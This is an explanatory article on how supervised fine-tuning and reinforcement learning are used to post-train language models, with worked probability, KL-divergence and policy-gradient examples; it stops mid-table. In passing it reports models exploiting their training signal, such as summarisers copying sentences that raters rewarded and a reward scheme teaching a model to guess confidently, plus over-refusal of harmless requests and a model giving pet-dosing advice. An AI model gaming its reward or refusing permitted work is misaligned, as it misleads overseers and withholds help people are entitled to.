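# Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning in the post-training of language models

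## What post-training is and why a pretrained model needs it

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is trained in two phases. In pretraining, it learns to predict how existing documents continue. Post-training is all the training that follows, and it turns this text predictor into an assistant that answers what people ask and keeps a civil tone. OpenAI describes it as the step that makes a model "safer and more usable". Most post-training uses two methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example responses. Reinforcement learning (RL) scores responses that the model has written and makes the better ones more likely.

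### Tokens and next-token prediction

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To produce text, a program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again. Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters, which number in the billions or more, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next in a document. It usually uses 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more of text from the web, books and code, according to *Lecture 1* of Nathan Lambert's course on post-training. A language model that has only been pretrained is called a base model.

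Because every token has a probability, so does every complete response to a prompt (the text a person gives the model). The probabilities multiply:

p(response | prompt) = p(token 1 | prompt) × p(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 has a probability of 0.18. For any prompt, a language model therefore defines a probability distribution over all possible responses. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both shift probability from some of those responses to others.

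### What a base model does with a question

An example from OpenAI's January 2022 *Aligning language models to follow instructions* shows why the shift is necessary. OpenAI gave its base model GPT-3 the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences." GPT-3 produced four similar requests, for explanations of gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution. InstructGPT, a post-trained version of GPT-3, replied that people went to the moon, took pictures and sent them back for everyone to see.

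GPT-3's output is a reasonable prediction. A line like that could easily appear in a list of classroom exercises, where the next line would be another exercise. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, gave much the same explanation in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), saying that GPT-3 continues the prompt as if it were text on a random webpage. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022), the InstructGPT paper, gives a similar example with computer code. When asked what a certain list in a program was for, GPT-3 wrote four multiple-choice options, labelled A to D, but gave no answer.

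Larger base models show a milder form of the same behavior. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) prompts Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model correctly supplies George W. Bush, then goes on to write about the governor of Florida, an executive order and some facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, names Bush, adds his dates in office and stops. The base model had the knowledge to answer, but its training had not taught it to write a short, complete answer.

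Careful prompting fixes some of this. GPT-3 did answer the code question about half the time, and it did better when the prompt began with a few examples of instructions and answers. People preferred the largest InstructGPT model to plain GPT-3 85% of the time, but to GPT-3 with such examples only 71% of the time. Lambert adds that base models have since become more flexible because developers now choose the data in late pretraining more carefully. But the most likely continuation of a text is still often not the most useful reply to the person who wrote it.

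### How developers measure "helpful" and "polite"

Developers rely on quick human judgements to assess helpfulness because nobody has a formula for it. The most common judgement is a choice between two responses to the same prompt. A model's win rate is the share of these comparisons it wins, and 50% means parity. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared GPT-4 with the older GPT-3.5 on 5,214 prompts that users had sent to the company's products. For each prompt, human raters saw one response from each model in random order, without knowing which model had written which, and judged whether each was what the user would have wanted. They preferred GPT-4's response on 70.2% of prompts. OpenAI had removed prompts with disallowed or sensitive content, so the comparison barely tests how either model refuses requests.

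A win rate also doesn't show why one response won, so Ouyang and colleagues had raters score overall quality from 1 to 7 and answer a list of yes-or-no questions. The questions covered whether the response followed the instruction, kept to explicit constraints such as a two-paragraph limit, invented facts, expressed a moral judgement, or would be inappropriate coming from a customer assistant. The last of these is the closest the list comes to measuring politeness. In OpenAI's published figures, raters found 81% of GPT-3's responses appropriate for a customer assistant, compared with 88% after supervised fine-tuning alone and 90% for InstructGPT, which was also trained with reinforcement learning.

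These measures can rank models differently. On tasks where the response should use only information in the prompt, GPT-3 made things up 41% of the time, InstructGPT 17% and the model with supervised fine-tuning alone 8%. Yet raters preferred InstructGPT's responses overall, with the supervised model second. A developer who tracked only the win rate would have missed that InstructGPT made things up about twice as often as the supervised model.

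Tone is harder to judge with a yes or no, and models learn it mostly from the comparisons. Lambert imagines a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day. A blunt reply tells the user to practise, sleep and stop overthinking. A warmer reply gives similar advice, but says that the stress is normal and suggests one practice run and choosing a point or two for the audience to remember. If raters keep choosing the warmer reply, the model can learn that preference without anyone defining warmth.

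A model can err by helping with something harmful or by refusing a harmless request because of a word in it. Lambert's example of the second error is "how to kill a linux process", a routine question about stopping a program. Harm is also hard to rate from the text alone. Ouyang and colleagues at first asked raters whether a response was potentially harmful, but dropped the question because it required too much guessing about how someone would use the text. Where helpfulness conflicted with truthfulness or harmlessness, they had raters put helpfulness first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. They said the second ordering was what they really cared about.

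All these numbers depend on who does the rating. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, who agreed with one another about 73% of the time. They had not written most of the prompts, so they had to infer what the customer wanted. A separate group of raters, who had supplied no training data, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, so the preference was not specific to the original group. But both groups were hired through the same two companies, and Ouyang and colleagues do not claim to have measured what people in general prefer.

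### Copying examples and scoring attempts

Supervised fine-tuning starts from a collection of prompts paired with good responses, which people write or another model generates. The model trains on next-token prediction, as in pretraining, but on this much smaller and more carefully chosen set. Each step makes the tokens of the example response a little more probable after that prompt. With enough examples, the model also answers prompts outside the collection instead of continuing their text. The method requires a person or model that can already produce good responses.

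Reinforcement learning starts from prompts alone. The model writes one or more responses, and each is scored by a person, a second model trained on people's judgements, or a program that checks the answer. Training then makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This only requires recognising a good response, which is often much easier than writing one. But a score can only reinforce what the model already writes at least occasionally, which is one reason to train on examples first. When preparing GPT-4, OpenAI added artificial examples of refusals in the style it wanted to the supervised stage, so that the model would write such refusals during reinforcement learning and they could be rewarded.

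### Policy, reward, reference model and KL divergence

Reinforcement learning is older than language models, and its vocabulary comes from control problems. A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. In Lambert's thermostat example, the situation is the room's temperature, the action is switching the heater on or off, and the reward is a number that is higher when the room stays near the target temperature. The thermostat switches at random at first, and over many trials it comes to favour the actions that earned more reward. For a language model, the situation is the prompt, the action is usually the whole response, the policy is the model itself, and the reward is a number that measures how good the response was.

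Training a language model differs from the thermostat example in two important ways. The heater changes the next temperature the thermostat reads, whereas in the standard set-up a model's response doesn't affect the next prompt. The thermostat also learns from scratch, while a language model can already write fluent text, an ability that careless training can ruin. The reward only approximates what people want, and some text that reads terribly still scores well. Developers therefore keep a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, called the reference model, and subtract from the reward a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from this copy.

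The usual measure of that movement is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions. With π for the policy, ρ for the reference model, x for the prompt and y for a response, it is a sum over all possible responses:

KL(π, ρ) = Σ π(y | x) × ln [ π(y | x) / ρ(y | x) ]

Suppose the moon-landing prompt had only two possible responses, an answer and a list of further requests. The reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and the trained policy gives the answer 0.9 and the list 0.1. The KL divergence of the policy from the reference model is then 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37. It would be zero if training had not changed the probabilities. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.51, so KL divergence, unlike an ordinary distance, depends on the order in which the distributions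 are compared.

For example, the reward could be 1 for an answer and 0 for a list, with a penalty of half the policy's divergence from the reference subtracted from it.

| Policy: answer / list | KL(policy, reference) | KL(reference, policy) | Average reward minus half of KL(policy, reference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 / 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 / 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.72 |
| 0.99 / 0.01 | 0.64 | 1.61 | 0.67 |

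Without the penalty, the policy in the bottom row would be the best of the three. With the penalty, its extra reward is smaller than the extra penalty for moving further from the reference model, so training would settle close to the middle row. As the policy's probability of writing the list approaches zero, KL(policy, reference) levels off at 0.69, while KL(reference, policy) grows without limit because the reference model writes the list half the time.

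### From simulated robots to text

Researchers had been training systems on human ratings for about a decade when Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, reduced the human feedback required enough to make the approach practical for large neural networks. They showed people pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and asked which behaviour was better. A second network learned to predict these choices, and its predictions served as the reward. The researchers used comparisons because people gave them more consistently than absolute scores. On eight simulated robotics tasks, training with 700 comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the true reward. On Atari, with 5,500 comparisons per game, the method matched ordinary reinforcement learning in some games but never got past the first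 level in one.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" describes training a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task for which nobody had a reward function, using 900 human comparisons collected in under an hour. The comparisons had to continue during training. When people gave them only at the start, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies.

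In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained an agent both to copy expert demonstrations and to score well on a reward learned from human comparisons. This agent beat one trained by imitation alone in seven of nine games.

A year later, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to language models. It treated a version of GPT-2 as a policy and trained it to continue passages from books in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. For each style, raters picked the best of four continuations 5,000 times. Raters then preferred the trained model to the original 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for description. The raters judged style, so the paper relied on the KL penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. Training models to summarise took 60,000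 judgements and went less well. The models learned to copy whole sentences from the article, possibly because some raters treated copying as a quick sign of accuracy.

In the November talk *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert (2026) traces the word "post-training" to OpenAI and dates its first prominent public use to the release of GPT-4 in March 2023. At that time, post-training could be seen as a finishing step. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 did equally well on multiple-choice exam questions before and after reinforcement learning, and in 2022 the company had said that InstructGPT's post-training used less than 2% of the computing power and data that pretraining did. Lambert also shows an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training and reinforcement learning rose from 5% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined computing in early 2024 to 55% in late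 2026, while pretraining fell from 67% to 7%.

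## How supervised fine-tuning works and where copying falls short

Supervised fine-tuning and pretraining both minimise the same loss, a number that falls as the training text becomes more probable under the model. For each token of an example response, the training program takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, then adds up the results. With x for the prompt and y₁, y₂, … for the tokens of the response:

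loss = − Σ ln p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Suppose the prompt is "What is the capital of France?" and the example response is "It is Paris." A token in the response with a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.11, and one with a probability of 0.2 has a loss of 1.61.

| Token of the example | Model's probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| It | 0.2 | 1.61 |
| is | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| Paris | 0.8 | 0.22 |
| . | 0.9 | 0.11 |
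| (end of response) | 0.3 | 1.20 |
| Whole response | 0.039 | 3.25 |

Most of the loss here comes from the first word and the marker that ends the response. The model already gives "Paris" a high probability, so this example mainly teaches it to answer briefly and stop. The model calculates each probability from the example's preceding text, even where it would have written something else.

Lambert explains that developers mask the prompt's tokens out of the loss so that the model learns to write responses, not to predict users' questions. In a conversation with several turns, they mask the user's turns and train on either all the assistant's turns or only the last one.

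The program then calculates how a small change in each of the model's parameters would affect the loss, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The model gives every token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026) gives the push on each token's score as its target probability minus its current probability. The target is 1 for the example's token and 0 for all others. "It" therefore gets an upward push of 0.8, while "Paris" gets only 0.2. If "The" had a probability of 0.5 as the opening word, it would get a downward push of 0.5.

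In practice, each step averages over a batch of examples. OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, was fine-tuned on batches of 256 prompts. Its learning rate, which sets the size of the steps, was a thirtieth of the pretraining rate. Lambert attributes such conservative settings to the smaller dataset and the already capable starting model.

### Where the examples come from

People write some of the examples. The contractors who rated InstructGPT's responses also wrote example answers to train it on. Other examples come from stronger models. Stanford's Alpaca project fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA on 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model. Developers can also have the model write several responses to each prompt and train it on the responses that pass a check, a method called rejection sampling.

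According to Lambert, human-written datasets with as few as 10,000 examples gave state-of-the-art results soon after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Large model-generated datasets now work best for most tasks. Lambert estimates that about a million prompts are enough to prepare a model for the later stages of post-training, and that returns diminish quickly after this point.

### LIMA and the case for small datasets

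In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) argued that far fewer examples could be enough. Their "superficial alignment hypothesis" is that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and later training teaches it which format and style to use with people. If so, a small set of good examples should turn a base model into an assistant.

They tested this by fine-tuning the 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMA on 1,000 examples, with no reinforcement learning. Four hundred came from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 from wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction and 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. The researchers wrote the other 200 in a uniform tone. They took only highly rated Stack Exchange answers of moderate length and dropped any written in the first person.

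Crowd workers then compared LIMA's responses with those of other models on 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's response equal or better 43% of the time against GPT-4, 46% against Anthropic's Claude, 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback. These figures include ties, so GPT-4 won outright on 57% of prompts. LIMA also did better than an Alpaca model of the same size trained on 52 times as many examples.

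In further tests on a smaller LLaMA model, increasing the number of Stack Exchange examples up to 16-fold didn't improve the responses, as graded by ChatGPT. Filtering the examples for quality and style raised the average grade by half a point on a six-point scale, and varied questions worked better than wikiHow's "how to" questions alone. The loss on held-out text got worse while the responses got better, so the researchers chose by hand when to stop training.

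Later work supports part of the hypothesis. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) measures how long a program must be to get a given level of performance from a model. Models that had only been pretrained could perform strongly, but often only with programs of megabytes or gigabytes. After post-training, less than a kilobyte was enough. On this account, pretraining supplies the ability and post-training makes it much easier to use.

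That is a bigger contribution than the word "superficial" suggests, and style can affect whether an answer is correct. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) found that the stylistic part of post-training mostly changes words that organise a response, especially at its start. In one example, opening with "To find" led the model to answer step by step, and this kind of structure made its answers more consistently correct. Lambert also limits LIMA's lesson to chat, where small, focused datasets do well if the model doesn't have to learn harder skills such as mathematics or coding.

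### What the loss and the examples leave out

Nothing in the loss identifies a bad response. Each step lowers the scores of the tokens that the example didn't use in proportion to how probable they were, regardless of how wrong they would have been. In the France example, "The" could begin an equally good answer, but because its probability is 0.5, it gets a downward push 50 times as strong as a nonsensical opening with a probability of 0.01.

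Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, also argues from learning theory that a teacher who shows only correct examples can leave a student with a false rule by omitting the cases that would expose it. If the student can try out answers and is told which are wrong, they will eventually discover the mistake. LIMA's training set included 13 examples of full or partial refusals, and the model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent. When a user asked what to slip into a neighbour's dog's food to quiet it, LIMA's response suggested an antihistamine and gave dosing guidelines. More examples of refusals would probably help, but none would mark the dosing advice as a mistake.

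The loss also gives every token the same weight, however much it matters. In a worked solution that begins "So 17 × 23 = 391", the model might give "So" a probability of 0.2 because it gives "Thus" a higher one, and give the last digit 0.9. "So" then adds about 15 times as much to the loss as the digit, although only a wrong digit would make the answer wrong. Xie and colleagues trace this to the assumption that every token in an example is the only right choice, and researchers have proposed several losses that weight tokens differently. But as the "To find" example shows, it is hard to tell in advance which tokens are trivial.

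The examples also limit what the model can learn. If training reached the lowest possible loss, the model would give each response, including the mistaken ones, the same probability as the people who wrote the examples did. It could still be more accurate than the average writer by always choosing the most probable answer, which may be right even if one writer in five makes a mistake.

This limit is fairly weak for format and tone. LIMA gave excellent responses to 45% of 20 prompts unlike anything in its training set, close to its 50% on a general sample. Its training set had no conversations with more than one turn, and in six of ten test conversations it failed to follow the prompt within three exchanges. After the researchers added 30 example dialogues to the training set, the share of excellent replies in conversations rose from 45% to 76%.

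### How small errors add up

During fine-tuning, the model predicts each token from flawless example text. When it answers a user, it continues its own text, including any mistakes. Robotics researchers encountered this mismatch first. Recordings of a careful driver rarely show the car near the edge of the road, so a system that copies them doesn't learn how to steer back.

Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell addressed the way errors compound when a system copies an expert in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). If a system has a 1% chance of slipping at each step, it has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of slipping at least once in 100 steps and leaving the situations its examples cover. If it never recovers, it will spend an average of about 37 of those steps in unfamiliar situations, compared with one if it always recovered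 at once. As long as slips are rare, the number of unfamiliar steps in this worst case grows with the square of the total number of steps. Their remedy, DAgger, has the system act for itself, asks the expert what to do in each situation it reaches and adds the answers to the training data. DAgger beat earlier methods at a racing game and at Super Mario Bros.

Language models often do better than this calculation suggests. *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019) found that models lost some quality when continuing their own text, but that the loss was limited and didn't grow as the text got longer. One likely reason is that pretraining covers far more than the fine-tuning examples, including many typos, false starts and corrections, so a slip rarely leads the model into completely unfamiliar text. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) disputes the assumption that errors are independent. A model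 can refer back to what it has written, and many tokens have little effect on later ones. The most common answer among several attempts at a problem is also often more accurate than a single attempt, which would be unlikely if errors piled up and made each attempt fail in a different way.

Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, describe a recent proof that the number of examples needed for copying does not explicitly depend on the task's length, given the standard loss and an expert the model is able to imitate. They show that this no longer holds when the expert makes random mistakes and the aim is to do as well as the expert would without them. If each token has a 1% chance of being corrupted, 37% of 100-token examples are clean, but only about one in 23,000 1,000-token examples are. The number of examples needed for copying likewise grows exponentially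 with length. In experiments on modular addition and school mathematics with an unreliable teacher, models that got the teacher's feedback on their own attempts did much better than models that copied.

Errors still accumulate when models carry out long tasks. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) gave models all the knowledge and planning they needed, so that they only had to carry out the steps. The models made more mistakes once their context contained earlier ones, although reasoning before answering reduced the effect. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes agents that leave out a filter or use a wrong ID, then build on the mistake for many steps and produce results that are consistent but wrong. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents that carry out long tasks, reports that asking a model to check its own reasoning without outside feedback doesn't reliably help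 and can make it less accurate. Many agents were also trained with reinforcement learning, so copying alone can't explain these failures.

### Does copying teach a model to make things up?

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in a 2023 talk that supervised fine-tuning can teach a model to make up facts. As The Decoder reported, he compared a pretrained model to a store of connected facts, and fine-tuning to learning how to use it. If a training example pairs a question about the genre of Star Wars with the answer "Sci-Fi", a model that already has that fact learns to state facts it has stored. If another example pairs a question about the title of the Han Solo spin-off film with the answer "Solo", a model that has never come across that title learns to guess confidently, even though the answer in the example is correct.

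Leo Gao had made a more general version of the argument in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* (2021). A model that imitates someone better informed will ask questions as rarely as that person does, guess what it doesn't know and act as if it had known all along. Schulman extended the worry to small models that copy ChatGPT's answers, since they know less than ChatGPT does. Goldberg concluded that knowledge questions require reinforcement learning, because the people who write examples cannot tell what the model knows. With reinforcement learning, made-up answers would usually score badly.

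Readers of Goldberg's essay raised two objections. The first was that the supervised version of InstructGPT made things up less often than the final model. But that comparison used tasks where the prompt contained the necessary information, whereas Schulman was talking about facts the model has to recall. The second was that training all of a model's weights should teach it the new fact rather than a habit of guessing.

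In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the argument on Google's PaLM 2-S. They sampled 170 answers to each of many factual questions and classed a fact as unknown if none was correct. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. If training stopped when accuracy on separate questions peaked, the unknown facts did almost no harm. With longer training, the model memorised them and got worse at questions it could previously answer. When it was trained only on unknown facts, its accuracy on the questions it had originally answered most reliably was 96% at the early stopping point but 56% at the end. The damage also spread to other kinds of question. For example, learning the locations of some places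 could make the model worse at naming the founders of companies.

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found the same effect in newer models while training all their weights, which answers the second objection. They invented people with a birth year, death year, degree subject and university, and trained a model on some of these biographies. When they then fine-tuned it on one attribute, such as university, using only people new to it, its accuracy on that attribute for the people it already knew fell by more than half. Even a few examples greatly reduced accuracy if every example of that attribute was about an unfamiliar person. Mixing in examples about familiar people reduced the loss. The model's attention to the person's name in the question had weakened, and adding a few examples about familiar people late in training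 largely restored it.

These experiments support Schulman's mechanism, but they also show how to avoid it without reinforcement learning. Developers can estimate what a model knows by sampling its answers, then match the fine-tuning examples to that knowledge. When Gekhman and colleagues removed the unknown facts, longer training did little harm. They note that the developers of Llama 3 also aligned their fine-tuning examples with what the model already knew. However, using only the facts a model knows best is not ideal. Training on facts the model sometimes got wrong gave 44% accuracy, compared with 41% for facts it always got right. Gekhman and colleagues take this as evidence that fine-tuning teaches more than style.

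Another option is to keep the unknown questions but change their answers to "I don't know". In a dataset where half the facts were unknown, this reduced correct answers from 43% of all test questions to 36%, but cut wrong answers from 57% to 22%. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) gave this answer to unfamiliar questions, and Llama 2 learned to say "I don't know" more often as questions became less familiar. It did not learn this when they gave the answer to the same number of questions chosen at random. Both studies used short answers, and checking what a model knows is much harder for a long biography that mixes familiar and unfamiliar facts.

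Kang and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning can teach a model to guess. With a reward of 2 for a correct answer and −3 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", their model guessed when questions were unfamiliar, because a wrong answer scored no worse than abstaining. When they changed the reward for "I don't know" to 0, the model increasingly abstained. With this reward, answering scores higher on average than abstaining only when the model has more than a 60% chance of being right.

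## How the reinforcement learning update differs from the supervised one

Supervised fine-tuning always raises the log-probability of the example response. In the basic reinforcement learning update, the training program samples a response from the model, scores it and subtracts the average score for that prompt. It then raises or lowers the response's log-probability in proportion to the difference.

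### Deriving the policy gradient

Reinforcement learning aims to raise the average reward. For a single prompt, with π(y) for the probability of response y and r(y) for its reward, the average reward J is:

J = Σ π(y) × r(y)

The sum runs over every possible response, so no program can compute it in full. A program can estimate an average by sampling, though, and the derivation puts the slope of J into that form. The gradient, written ∇, is a list of slopes, one per parameter, each giving how fast a quantity changes as that parameter changes. The rewards don't depend on the parameters, so:

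∇J = Σ r(y) × ∇π(y)

The slope of a logarithm is ∇ ln π(y) = ∇π(y) / π(y). Rearranging this and substituting it gives the policy gradient:

∇J = Σ π(y) × r(y) × ∇ ln π(y)

The reinforcement learning gradient is an average over the model's own responses. The program can estimate it by sampling a few responses, multiplying the gradient of each one's log-probability by its reward, and taking the mean. Ronald Williams published this method, REINFORCE, in 1992. PPO and GRPO, the best-known reinforcement learning algorithms for language models, build on it.

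If all rewards are positive, this rule pushes up every sampled response, and good responses gain only because they are pushed harder. Subtracting a constant from every reward fixes this without changing the average update. The constant cancels out because the probabilities always add up to 1, so Σ π(y) × ∇ ln π(y) = Σ ∇π(y) = 0. A well-chosen constant also makes the estimate less noisy. The usual choice is the average reward for the prompt, and the reward minus this average is called the advantage. Lambert's textbook chapter *Reinforcement Learning* splits the update into two factors, the direction that makes a response more likely and a number for how good the response was.

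In most games, each move changes the position the player faces next, and the player may score points along the way. The algorithm has to work out which moves earned those points, and it usually discounts later rewards. Lambert, in *Training Overview*, contrasts this with language models, where an episode is usually one prompt and one response, with a single undiscounted score at the end. Since the log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, every token gets the same advantage in the basic method. If a 500-token reply goes wrong only in its last sentence, the update lowers the probability of all 500 tokens. The good tokens regain probability only because they also appear in replies that score well. Tasks with several turns, such as tool use, are closer to games.

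### One question, three replies

Suppose a shop refunds opened items, and a customer asks the model whether it does. The model might give a curt "Yes" (A), a polite yes with an offer to help (B), or a polite apology that wrongly refuses the refund (C). To keep the arithmetic short, this example gives each complete reply one logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability.

Supervised fine-tuning on B pushes each reply's logit by its target minus its probability, as with single tokens. Reinforcement learning pushes each logit, on average, by the reply's probability times its advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward. The average reward here is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.4.

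| Reply | Probability | Reward | Advantage | Supervised push (example B) | Average RL push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: curt but right | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| B: polite and right | 0.2 | 1.0 | +0.6 | +0.8 | +0.12 |
| C: polite but wrong | 0.3 | 0 | −0.4 | −0.3 | −0.12 |

The supervised update lowers the logit of A, the acceptable reply, the most, only because A is the most probable reply. The reinforcement learning update leaves A's logit unchanged, because A scores exactly the average, and lowers only the wrong answer's logit. The reinforcement learning update is also much smaller, partly because the model writes B only one time in five.

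A real update uses samples, so it is noisier than the average update. A sample of B changes the logits of A, B and C by −0.30, +0.48 and −0.18. A sample of C changes them by +0.20, +0.08 and −0.28, and a sample of A changes nothing. The changes to A's logit cancel out only over many samples.

They also cancel only at the start. As B becomes more common, the average reward rises above 0.4, so A's advantage turns negative. If the model were trained on this prompt with each method in small steps until B reached 0.5, supervised fine-tuning would leave A at about 0.29 and C at 0.21, while reinforcement learning would leave them at about 0.35 and 0.15. With enough further training, both methods would give B nearly all the probability.

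### The KL penalty and its optimum

In reinforcement learning, the policy with the highest average reward writes only top-scoring responses, because any probability on a lower-scoring response reduces the average. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) make this point in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* and note that it holds even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. They cite earlier work on translation, summarisation and dialogue in which training for reward alone made text less fluent and less varied.

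The usual remedy is the KL penalty. With ρ for the reference model, training maximises:

average reward − β × KL(π, ρ)

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. This objective has an exact optimum:

π*(y) = ρ(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. With β = 0.5, the exponential is 2.23 for A, 7.39 for B and 1 for C. Multiplying by the starting probabilities gives 1.11, 1.48 and 0.30, and dividing by their total of 2.89 gives about 0.39, 0.51 and 0.10.

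| β | A: curt but right | B: polite and right | C: polite but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.00 |

Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior belief and the reward as the evidence. Two replies with the same reward keep their original odds relative to each other, which preserves some variety. A reply with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero whatever its reward.

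### Supervised fine-tuning as a policy gradient

If the program sampled B, gave it a reward of 1 and subtracted no baseline, the policy gradient would push the logits by −0.5, +0.8 and −0.3, exactly as the supervised update does. Supervised fine-tuning is therefore a policy gradient in which every example has a reward of 1 and someone else wrote the responses. *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) describes it as an off-policy algorithm with the advantage fixed at 1. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) contrasts this fixed value with GRPO's baseline, the average score of several responses to the same prompt, which changes as the model improves.

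Training is on-policy when the current model writes the responses and off-policy when they come from another source, such as a person or a stronger model. In *On the Generalization of SFT*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) worked out how to get the supervised update from on-policy samples. The reward would be 1 for an exact match with the example and 0 for anything else, and the program would divide the reward by the model's probability of writing the example. A match would then count five times in the refund case, and a million times for a reply that the model writes once in a million attempts.

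Wu and colleagues blame this weighting for unstable training and poor generalisation. Multiplying each token's loss by the token's probability cancels the weighting. On five mathematics tests, this correction raised the average score of a 1.5-billion-parameter model by 15.7 points, compared with 2.1 for ordinary supervised fine-tuning. But the large weight also lets supervised fine-tuning teach a response that the model would almost never write. Xie and colleagues note that a low probability can mean either a doubtful example or a gap in the model's knowledge, and weighting by probability weakens the update in both cases.

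Reinforcement learning also differs from supervised fine-tuning in pushing down bad responses. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, separated this from the effect of on-policy sampling by training a small Qwen model on science questions in four ways:

| | Learns only from correct responses | Also learns from incorrect responses |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own responses | REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 | GRPO |
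| Responses from elsewhere | Supervised fine-tuning | SimPO, which compares good and bad responses |

For the same accuracy, both on-policy methods moved the model much less from its starting point, measured by KL divergence. Whether a method used incorrect responses made little difference. This result comes from one model on one task, but it has a plausible mechanism, since an on-policy update can only reweight responses the model already gives.

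Shenfeld and colleagues also proved that, under idealised conditions and with rewards of 1 and 0, the policy gradient reaches the fully correct policy closest to the starting model. If the refund reward checked only whether the answer was right, this policy would drop C and keep A and B in their original ratio, with probabilities of about 0.71 and 0.29, so the model would mostly give the curt answer, A. The simple three-logit update would favour A even more, since it starts by raising A's logit by 0.15 and B's by 0.06.

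### The two directions of KL divergence

Both methods can also be seen as moving the model towards a target distribution. For supervised fine-tuning, the target is the distribution q that the examples come from. For reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, it is the optimum π* above. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, set out the two identities:

average supervised loss = KL(q, π) + a constant

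average reward − β × KL(π, ρ) = β ln Z − β × KL(π, π*)

The constant measures the randomness in the examples, which training cannot change. In the refund case with β = 0.5, β ln Z is 0.53 and the KL divergence of the starting model from the optimum is 0.26. By the second identity, the starting model's average reward is 0.53 − 0.5 × 0.26 = 0.40.

Supervised fine-tuning minimizes KL(q, π), which weights each response by how often it appears in the examples, q. *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) shows that this penalty is infinite if the model, π, gives zero probability to any example response. The model therefore has to give some probability to every example, right or wrong. Reinforcement learning minimizes KL(π, π*), which weights each response by how often the model writes it. The penalty is small for dropping a good response if other good ones remain, but large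 for writing responses that the target, π*, makes very unlikely.

Suppose the target gives two good replies a probability of 0.49 each and a bad one 0.02. One policy spreads its probability evenly, and another puts nearly all of it on the first good reply.

| Policy | KL(target, policy), as in supervised fine-tuning | KL(policy, target), as in penalised RL |
|---|---|---|
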